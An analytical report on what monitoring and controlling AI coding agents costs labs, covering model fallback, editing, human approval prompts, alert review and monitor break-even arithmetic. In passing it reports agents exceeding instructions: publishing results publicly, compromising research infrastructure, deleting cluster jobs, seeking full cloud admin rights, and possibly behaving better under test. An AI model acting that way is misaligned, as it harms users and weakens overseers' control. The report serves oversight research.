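Anthropic's products avoid repeated switching by staying on the weaker model. Claude Code does so until the user changes it back. Anthropic's automatic fallback for developers does so for about an hour, so that they don't keep paying for attempts that Anthropic's safeguards would predictably refuse.

Letting a trusted model finish the task saves computing but can do more harm to the work than having it write a single step. In the 100-step example, the chance of success is 57.5% if the trusted model takes over halfway and finishes the task, and 89.7% if it writes one step and hands the task back. A lab whose monitor often raises false alarms would therefore fail many more tasks if it switched permanently after each one.

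### What happens in products that reroute requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both reroute some customer requests to weaker models, mainly to keep people from misusing a powerful model, for example to build a cyberattack. A lab's internal monitor would be used to catch agents that exceed their authority, so these products' rerouting rates are a poor guide to how often a lab would defer to a weaker model. The products do show what happens to a user's work when a different model takes over.

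GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI used automatic classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, instead. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and that the classifiers may occasionally flag legitimate work.

At first, OpenAI's checks generally applied to whole accounts. Customers who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. An account-level check makes a false alarm much more disruptive, because the weaker model may also get unrelated work. For developers who connect directly to some of its newer models, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access and return an error, so the work may stop.

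Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 were stricter. When the model came out in June 2026, the company said that fewer than 5% of sessions would fall back to Opus 4.8, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian news report. Anthropic calls the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 "intentionally broad" and tells people who do routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks. It also admits that the safeguards stop some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes an early test in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch. The same question soon got a normal answer.

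Neither company has published the share of reroutings that were mistaken. However, Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. These include biology and the development of advanced AI models, but not cybersecurity. False positives are therefore probably more common in cybersecurity, which is also the category closest to a coding agent's ordinary work.

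The classifiers also read everything the model reads, including files and search results. A file in the project could therefore cause a coding agent to switch to a weaker model, even if the user asked for something harmless.

Occasional fallbacks to a weaker model don't seem to remove most of the benefit of a stronger one. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 taking over where necessary, still scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 alone on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. But there is no score for Fable 5 without the fallback, so it's impossible to tell how much the switches lowered its score.

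Users may object more to a hidden change than to a visible one. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected anyway, partly because researchers would not know whether they were measuring the model's real ability. Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

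A lab's own researchers would have the same problem. If a trusted model wrote part of an experiment without their knowledge, they could mistake its errors for the stronger model's. Both companies show users which model answered, and a lab could do the same with almost no extra work.

### What editing saves

An editor needs to read about as much as a substitute, because it can't safely change a command without context on what the command is for. It saves money on writing only when the action is long. If the agent proposes a new 4,000-token file with one dangerous line, rewriting the whole file at Opus 5.5's price would cost 8 cents, while a 100-token correction would cost 0.2 cents. Reading 80,000 tokens of history would cost 32 cents in both cases.

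The larger benefit is that editing keeps nearly all of the stronger model's file. But the editor has to understand how the dangerous line relates to the rest. For example, it can delete a line that uploads data to an outside website if nothing depends on the upload, but doing so breaks the program if the next line uses the website's reply.

Some bad edits are harder to notice. An editor could limit the branch deletion to branches already merged into the main code. That is safer, but it keeps abandoned branches that were never merged, which may be the ones the user most wanted to remove. The command would run without an error, and the agent might report that the clean-up was complete. The harness could show the agent the rewritten command to prevent this, but the agent might then try to restore its own version.

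Since most alarms are false, the editor would mostly receive harmless commands. Editing then has an advantage over blocking, because an editor that finds nothing wrong can return the command unchanged and the agent continues normally.

Whether editing wastes less time than blocking depends on how often the editor breaks harmless commands. Suppose a wrongly refused command wastes one minute and a broken one takes ten minutes to find and repair (both figures are assumed). Ignoring the editor's own running time, editing wastes less time only if the editor breaks fewer than one harmless command in ten. Unlike a refusal, an edit can also leave part of the danger in place, so the monitor should check the rewritten command before it runs.

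### What OpenAI learned from reviewing code

OpenAI's automated code reviewer is the closest measured practice to editing. It reads pull requests and comments on problems, but leaves the author to decide whether to change anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how the company balanced its precision, the share of its comments that are correct, against its recall, the share of real problems it finds. They want each comment to have a positive value by this formula:

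**chance the comment is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose that a correct comment saves a developer an hour, that checking any comment takes five minutes, and that a wrong one wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses eight. A reviewer that adds many doubtful comments can therefore find more problems and still waste developers' time, which is why OpenAI put precision first.

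The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that the cloud version of Codex writes by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. Across all its comments at OpenAI, the figure is 52.7%. More than 80% of user reactions to its comments are positive, so the reviewer doesn't seem to burden users much.

These figures would be less reassuring if the reviewer edited the code instead of commenting on it. Out of 1,000 pull requests written by Codex, 360 get comments. Assuming one comment on each, authors would change the code after about 166 comments and leave it alone after the other 194. An ignored comment takes a little time to read, but a reviewer that rewrote the code itself would have made 194 changes that the authors apparently didn't want. Some of the ignored comments were probably correct but too minor to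 act on, so this doesn't measure how often the reviewer's edits would break something.

Most earlier attempts at automated code review showed a model only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. These reviews were the fastest, but the model often missed how the change affected the rest of the project. When OpenAI let the reviewer explore the whole project and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. An editor that saw only the suspicious command would skip nearly all of the reading, but it would probably make the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewers that saw little more than the changed lines.

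Finding a fault can also take much less computing than writing the code did. In a test that included only problems people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. But when Trębacz and colleagues reduced the computing available to the reviewer, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

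An editor has to correct the fault as well as find it. At OpenAI, the code's author writes the correction, often with help from Codex, so the process is closer to a refusal with a reason than to editing. The author also has time to test the correction before the code is merged, while an edited command runs almost immediately.

OpenAI's reviewer is also as capable as the agent whose code it checks, because both use the same underlying model. A trusted editor would usually be weaker, so it might overlook faults that OpenAI's reviewer would catch.

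## What does it cost to have people approve the actions?

Approving actions by hand takes hours and may catch few of the dangerous ones. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of every 10,000 actions leave the sandbox. Approving all of them would take the user three hours, assuming 15 seconds each. In a test by Anthropic, people approving commands one at a time stopped only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous ones, and many users avoid the prompts altogether. Staff who read alerts afterwards spend much less time, because automatic filters leave them roughly 50 cases a week.

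### Three hours of approvals

Fifteen seconds per approval may be too long an estimate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated assistant, such as buying travel insurance. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, 720 approvals would take about an hour and a half. But Yan described each action in plain language, and a shell command can take longer to understand.

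The user also has to be available when the agent asks for approval. The agent in *SAFETY SENTRY* would take a little over ten hours to perform 10,000 actions and would make 720 requests in that time, or about one every 52 seconds. A user who answered immediately could do little else. If the user checked every ten minutes and approved one request each time, the agent would be idle about 90% of the time and would need 120 hours to get through all the requests. With Auto-review, only three requests reach the user, so checking every ten minutes would delay the agent by about 15 minutes in total.

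The burden grows with the number of agents. OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own. At one request every 52 seconds, the average researcher would spend about seven hours a day approving actions. Agents that often wait for tests to finish would ask less often, but half as many requests would still take about three and a half hours a day.

### Getting back to work

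These estimates leave out the time a programmer needs to pick up other work after an interruption. *Breaking the Flow* (Ma, Huang and Leach, 2024) measured this with 20 computer science students, who answered questions about short pieces of code while messages popped up on screen. Two kinds of message from people in authority each added about 164 seconds to the time spent on a problem.

If one approval request in ten interrupted other work and delayed the user by 164 seconds, the 72 interruptions would add 3.3 hours, more than the approvals themselves would take. But 164 seconds is only a rough guide. The delay was longest on the easiest problem, at 230 seconds, and only 24 seconds on the hardest, which could be chance. Some results in a separate code review task were also hard to explain, including a combination of interruptions that seemed to shorten the work by half an hour.

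Users who watch the agent can avoid interruptions, but they get nothing else done. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, which many felt was a waste of time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, but found it hard to concentrate because they couldn't predict when the agent would finish or need them. One said a task might take five seconds or an hour.

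Developers who run several agents also have to notice which one is waiting for input. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 such developers at Microsoft Research, most of whom usually ran three sessions at once. The developers missed requests for input, lost track of which session was doing what, and struggled to remember where they had left off. With a tool that planned the work, kept a log and showed which agents needed attention, 16 developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate, but they didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents. A lab could therefore make each interruption less disruptive without removing any.

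### What the attention buys

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks this suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, a user who checked every action and refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.99% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, so they evidently do read some of what the agent puts in front of them. Plans also give them more to disagree with, since a plan can be safe and still be a bad way to do the job. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). The first two problems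 are probably easier to see in a plan than in a single command.

Anthropic tested permission prompts in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

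The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. On this evidence, a second check by a person adds very little when the person sees the same kind of prompt.

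Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains at least part of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared.

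The study probably exaggerates how careless engineers are with their own systems, because the testers had nothing to lose. But dangerous commands are much rarer in real work than one per session, which gives engineers less reason to stay alert. The planted command may also have had little to do with the tester's task, which would have made it easier for auto mode to catch, since its monitor compares actions with the user's request. Anthropic sells auto mode and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

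People can do better with different prompts. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the user's request. They reviewed only 18 actions, seven of which they should have refused, and the prompts explained what each action would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. Clearer prompts might therefore help, although a third of Yan's participants still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet without being asked to.

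Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose the mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as well as auto mode did.

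Asking people to approve more actions may make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that this could happen in a model of a reviewer who gets tired.

### How users avoid the prompts

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. A rule that covers only a project's tests can be sensible, but Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

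A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of these may have run on disposable machines, where an agent could do little damage. If the sessions without checks were as risky as the rest, and users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, manual approval would stop only about 10% of all dangerous commands.

OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration at having to approve mundane steps, such as simple scripts and ordinary network requests.

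Switching off approval prompts can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases because they faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user had approved a command whose effects the prompt didn't make clear. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

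A workaround for approval prompts can also stay in use after the reason for it is gone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes an internal agent that was still following old instructions to start its helper agents with permission checks off. One helper deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic learned of the problem only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs.

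Letting users write better rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yan asked another 35 people to choose in advance whether the assistant should always, never or only with permission do things like spend money or delete files. They chose "only with permission" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved two-thirds. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against instead having software learn a user's preferences from past approvals. Drawing on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, they argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

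### What fewer prompts save

Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than with the previous default. The two figures aren't comparable because they measure different things in different products.

Reducing the number of prompts saves proportionally less time, because the prompts that remain tend to be harder. Yan also tested a version in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the user. The number of prompts fell by 44%, but the time people spent fell by only 16%, to 120 seconds. Each remaining decision took about 12 seconds instead of eight. The three questions that Auto-review leaves in every 10,000 actions could easily take several minutes each, but the total would still be far less than three hours.

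Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't say whether "ship" means merged or only submitted. If it means submitted, some of the extra pull requests may have been rejected later, and colleagues would still have had to review them.

The time users save on answering prompts probably can't explain the whole 25%. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, or about four hours per working day. If a user answered 100 prompts a day and spent 15 seconds on each, that would take 25 minutes. With a ninth as many prompts, the user would save about 22 minutes, or 9% of those four hours. Some of the rest could come from users concentrating better and the agent spending less time idle. But the most enthusiastic users may have been the first to adopt auto mode, and they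 might have produced more pull requests anyway.

A lab can have a model approve most actions and ask people about only the rest. An engineer at Nuro built a system in which a small model approved about 90% of the agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack, a workplace messaging service. If such a system sent people a tenth of the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration, they would spend 18 minutes answering. The engineer abandoned the project once auto mode came out.

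Automatic approval also takes some control away from users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to frequent prompts: a model that reviews actions by rules the user may have little say in. Removing the prompts frees less attention than the drop in interruptions suggests, because many users keep watching even when they don't have to approve each step. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

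### What people still approve by hand

Some auto mode users go back to manual approval for work where a mistake would be especially serious. An engineer at Gusto checks every action when Claude Code works on production infrastructure or changes data through live services. The manager who runs the engineering platform at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but he checks each review Claude Code writes of a colleague's pull request before it goes out.

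Vorwerck interviewed these people for Anthropic's website, so they are probably more satisfied with auto mode than most users. Their exceptions are still informative, because they had little reason to keep prompts they found useless. Users reviewing messages know things that a monitor can't easily find out, such as whether a colleague would take a comment badly. The case for manual approval is less clear for production systems, where an engineer who knows the system may spot a mistake that the monitor would miss, but might also approve the twentieth command as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did. Saving manual approval for a few short sessions should at least reduce fatigue.

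### Staff who read alerts

Reviewing alerts after the fact takes up the time of a lab's safety and security staff rather than that of the engineer running the agent. In June 2026, staff at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. By August, Anthropic's system was sending about 50 records of agents' work a week to the company's AI control researchers, according to the blog post on its risk report. If each took 20 minutes to read, the reading would have grown from about 10 hours a week to about 17.

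OpenAI's load was similar. It had about 1,000 moderate alerts in the five months to March 2026, or about 46 a week. Reading them at the same speed would take 15 hours a week.

Staff spend so little time reading because automatic filters discard nearly everything first. If OpenAI's monitor had covered only ten million sessions in those five months and wrongly sent one in every thousand to staff, they would have received about 460 false alarms a week. Reading those would have taken 154 hours a week, nearly four people's full-time work.

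A small reading load can also mean that staff see too little. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) question whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes that agents make to a lab's code. Anthropic has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If alerts increase with the amount of monitored work, the company will have to assign more people or filter them more strictly.

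Alert fatigue can weaken a lab's safeguards as well as the attention of the people reading the alerts. A lab might gradually drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, according to Help Net Security's account of the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues. Each cut would save staff time and seem reasonable, but together the cuts could leave gaps in monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic lab, so they identified a plausible risk but did not observe it happening.

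Urgent alerts add a fixed staffing cost. OpenAI sets a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, so if agents work through the night, somebody has to be on call all night, even in a week without urgent alerts.

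## How do these costs shape what labs adopt?

Labs mostly check an action before it runs if it could do immediate harm that is hard to undo, and they review much of the rest later. A cheap check can be worth its cost even if it stops only one harmful action in about 120,000 tries, as long as it rarely stops harmless work. The cost of responding to a flagged action matters much less than the cost of the check, so cost probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic block actions instead of editing them or handing them to a trusted model.

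### Where labs put their checks

Anthropic designed auto mode's monitor to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and used similar criteria to grade the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

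Publishing something is hard to undo even when the lab notices quickly. OpenAI told one of its agents to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, but the agent opened a public pull request on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed it, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak probably did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a more sensitive file either.

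Reversibility only partly explains which actions get checked, though. Auto-review checks actions that would leave the sandbox, but an agent can overwrite a programmer's unsaved work without leaving it. The sandbox limits how far damage can spread, so whether an action would leave it is a rough guide to how serious the action could be. This is also easier to check than reversibility, because the harness can tell where an action would run but may need a model to judge whether somebody could undo it.

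Delay also shapes what labs adopt. OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security, so it must review irreversible actions as well as reversible ones. IT Brief UK also reports that OpenAI hoped to check actions before they ran once the monitor was faster. OpenAI was therefore reviewing some actions late because the monitor was slow, and not only because those actions could wait.

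Labs would still need later review even with a faster monitor, because a check on one action may come too early to detect harm that builds up over a session.

### When a check pays for itself

A check before execution is worth its cost when:

**share of harmful actions × share caught × loss > cost per check + false alarm rate × cost of a false stop**

The left side is the average loss one check prevents, and the right side is what the check costs. Suppose one checked action in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, each check costs half a cent, the false alarm rate is 0.4%, and each false stop costs $1. All five values are assumptions, although the 83% and the 0.4% match Anthropic's March test of auto mode.

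The lab then needs about 120,000 checks to stop one harmful action. The checks cost about $600 and the false stops cost about $480, so the monitor breaks even if the harmful action would have cost the lab about $1,080.

The table changes one part of the example at a time. It assumes that an engineer's time costs $100 an hour.

| Change to the example | Loss at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|
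| None | $1,080 |
| One action in 10,000 is harmful | $108 |
| One action in a million is harmful | $10,800 |
| A false stop costs $10 | $5,400 |
| An engineer waits one second for each check | $4,400 |
| Auto mode's fast stage decides alone (93.4% caught, 8.5% false alarms) | $9,600 |
| A person spends 15 seconds on each action (13.6% caught, no false stops) | $306,000 |

The one-second wait costs almost three cents of the engineer's time, more than five times as much as the check itself. This is a good reason to exempt file reads and other harmless steps from the check when somebody is watching. In an overnight run, the same second costs almost nothing.

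Without auto mode's second stage, false stops would cost so much that the break-even loss would be about nine times as high.

The most important unknown is the share of actions that are harmful, which no lab seems to have published for the actions it checks. A tenfold error in that share changes the break-even loss tenfold. The catch rate matters less. Anthropic's test was small, but a true catch rate anywhere from 70% to 91% would put the break-even loss between about $1,290 and $990.

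The share of harmful actions also changes with each new model. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the share also fell by half, the break-even loss would double to about $2,170. The real improvement may be smaller, since a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. A lab that trusts its new model more may also give it wider access, which would increase the loss from each mistake.

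A lab that reviews sessions afterwards should count only the loss that the review would come too late to prevent. Suppose an engineer would need an hour, at a cost of $100, to restore the branches an agent deleted from a shared server. That is far below $1,080, so the deletion alone wouldn't justify checking every action beforehand.

But the lab can set different rules for different actions. Assuming one in 1,000 deletions on a shared server is harmful, a check on those deletions breaks even at about $11. Google and Anthropic seem to handle these deletions differently, and either approach could be sensible, depending on how often each company's agents delete the wrong thing.

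### The actions auto mode stopped

At Anthropic, auto mode stopped a mass process kill that threatened training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The kill would probably have cost more than $1,080. Training jobs normally save their progress at intervals, so Anthropic would have lost the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. If 300 GPUs had each lost six hours of work at $3 an hour (all assumed figures), the loss would have been $5,400. At the costs in the example, $5,400 would pay for 600,000 checks and the false stops they caused.

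The other two incidents are harder to price. When the agent tried to put an internal report on a public code-sharing site, the possible loss depended on what the report contained, which Anthropic doesn't say. The agent that tried to get full administrative control of a cloud account wouldn't have caused any immediate damage, but its wider permissions would have made a later mistake or break-in worse. If one such grant in 1,000 led to a loss of $1 million (assumed figures), the average loss would be $1,000 per grant, almost exactly the break-even point.

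Anthropic says that in all three cases the agent either found a safer way to continue or asked the user, so stopping it didn't end the task. The company doesn't say how many checks it ran for each such incident. Without that number, the incidents show that a single catch can be valuable, but not that auto mode's catches have been worth the expense of its checks.

### Why blocking is the usual response

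By the same arithmetic, labs could probably afford more elaborate responses. At the list prices for Anthropic's models, having Opus 5.5 take over one step after 80,000 tokens of history costs about 32 cents. If that raised the cost of a false stop from $1 to $1.32, the break-even loss would rise only from about $1,080 to $1,240. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the lab pays for the response so rarely that its price hardly matters. At 8.5%, the takeovers would add almost three cents to every check, which would give the lab a good reason to avoid them.

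A more likely explanation is that blocking suits the mistakes that labs mainly want to prevent. If an agent means well but goes too far, a refusal with a reason may be enough for it to find a better way. If it is unclear what the user wanted, the user can clarify, but a weaker trusted model is unlikely to know. Such a model is most useful when the lab suspects the agent's intentions, and OpenAI didn't build Auto-review for that case.

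Costs also affect how strict the blocking is. Trębacz and colleagues judged Auto-review by whether it satisfied the security teams without hindering the researchers. A monitor that satisfied only the security teams might have remained an experiment.

### What labs have given up for other safeguards

OpenAI has accepted much more disruption than a delay of a few seconds per action. In July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran code during training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions.

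OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give an amount.

Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It was also worried about Astra, and its rules committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

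On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI. That increase offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the training work OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by about 2%.

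The restrictions therefore left few of OpenAI's GPUs idle. They mainly delayed Astra and required engineering work to move it. The figures cover just one week, and they don't show whether the replacement research was as valuable. A monitor, by contrast, occupies chips that could be doing other work.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment weren't good enough by January.

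Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Assuming 100 people at $10,000 a week each, six weeks of this work would cost $6 million. That would pay for about 670 million checks and their false stops in the earlier example.

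Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about 11.5% of a year, whereas a monitor that slowed all of a lab's research by 1% would set it back less than four days a year. Next to that, even a fairly slow check seems to cause little delay. This comparison overstates the difference, however, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and so lost less than six weeks of progress.

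Some observers doubt that the delay cost Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the news made headlines, possibly because a major stock index was adding the company that day. Tech Trenches still believes the delay was real, partly because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

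Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

These decisions show that both labs will accept weeks of delay when their leaders think the danger is serious. They are weaker evidence that labs will accept checks on coding agents. Anthropic wanted to protect its next model from theft and improve its alignment, while OpenAI wanted to contain models during training and testing. A company's leaders can also decide on a pause once, and it eventually ends, whereas a check on each action delays engineers every day, and many of them can change their own settings.

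### Who bears the loss

The break-even rule gives a different answer if other people bear some of the loss. Suppose an agent does $100,000 of damage to another company, and the lab expects to pay only $500 of it. Checking would be worthwhile for the two companies together, but not for the lab alone. Unless the lab chooses to count the whole loss anyway, it needs an outside reason to do so, such as legal liability or damage to its reputation.

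Competition can make a lab less willing to accept the burden of safety measures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the worry that a lab will fall behind if it takes on that burden and its rivals don't. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing the risk of one developer pausing while others continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Competition should discourage checks on individual actions less. These checks take seconds or minutes and protect the lab's own code and training runs, so a lab can benefit from them whatever its rivals do.

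### What governments ask for

No American law or agreement discussed here requires a lab to block, edit, defer or resample a suspicious action. According to Help Net Security, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risk from using those models internally, with quarterly summaries. A lab could meet those duties with any of the four responses, or with monitoring alone. The law may still encourage checks, because a lab with weak safeguards would have to report the remaining risk.

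On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions: NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency; and CISA, which helps protect the country's computer networks and infrastructure. Their advice comes closest to recommending particular responses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies want developers to be able to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. They also recommend automatically shutting down the affected session and pausing similar agents after an incident.

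The practices are voluntary and mainly concern training and evaluation, although companies can also apply them to agents in everyday use. The agencies recommend real-time monitors, but that doesn't necessarily mean every action must wait for a verdict. They also want developers to keep records of rejected actions when an investigation needs them. Blocked actions are easy to record, but a lab that used resampling would have to save the discarded attempts separately.

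National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts used them that way, a lab that had no way to block its agents' actions might have to pay more after an accident. That would raise its expected loss, so more checks would be worth their cost.

The White House accord, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord calls for companies to keep their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, but it doesn't set a single method for testing this, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

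The companies have since agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of independent board members should aim to review compliance by the same day. The White House describes the controls as monitoring the alignment of models. Labs could meet that description by reviewing their agents' actions after the fact, though the January standards could be more specific.

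### Is the cost worth bearing?

Labs have good reason to make cheap checks standard. Suppose a researcher's agents need 1,000 checks a day. At half a cent per check plus the cost of false stops, that comes to $9 a day, or 1.5% of the $600 of inference that OpenAI's median researcher used daily in August. Most engineers would otherwise approve actions by hand, which costs more and caught far fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

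Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that slowing down was a good first step but that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. Auto mode and Auto-review, which can both prevent an action, were already in use by then. But a lab with good checks on its engineers' agents can still have weak ones elsewhere. Neither system stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from a research evaluation and not from an engineer's coding session.

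The usual argument against stricter checks, which Trębacz and colleagues also make, is that they can make a lab less safe by driving frustrated users to riskier settings. Suppose a lab replaced a monitor that catches 83% of harmful actions with a stricter one that catches 95%. If all engineers' work was equally risky and false alarms led a fifth of them to switch the new monitor off, the lab would catch only 76% of harmful actions. The stricter monitor would be an improvement only if fewer than about one in eight engineers switched it off.

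A lab can make the monitor compulsory, as OpenAI has done with Auto-review for internal use of Codex, so that engineers can't simply switch it off. False alarms then mainly disrupt their work. Engineers may still ask for exceptions, and a manager who sees a project falling behind has a reason to grant them.

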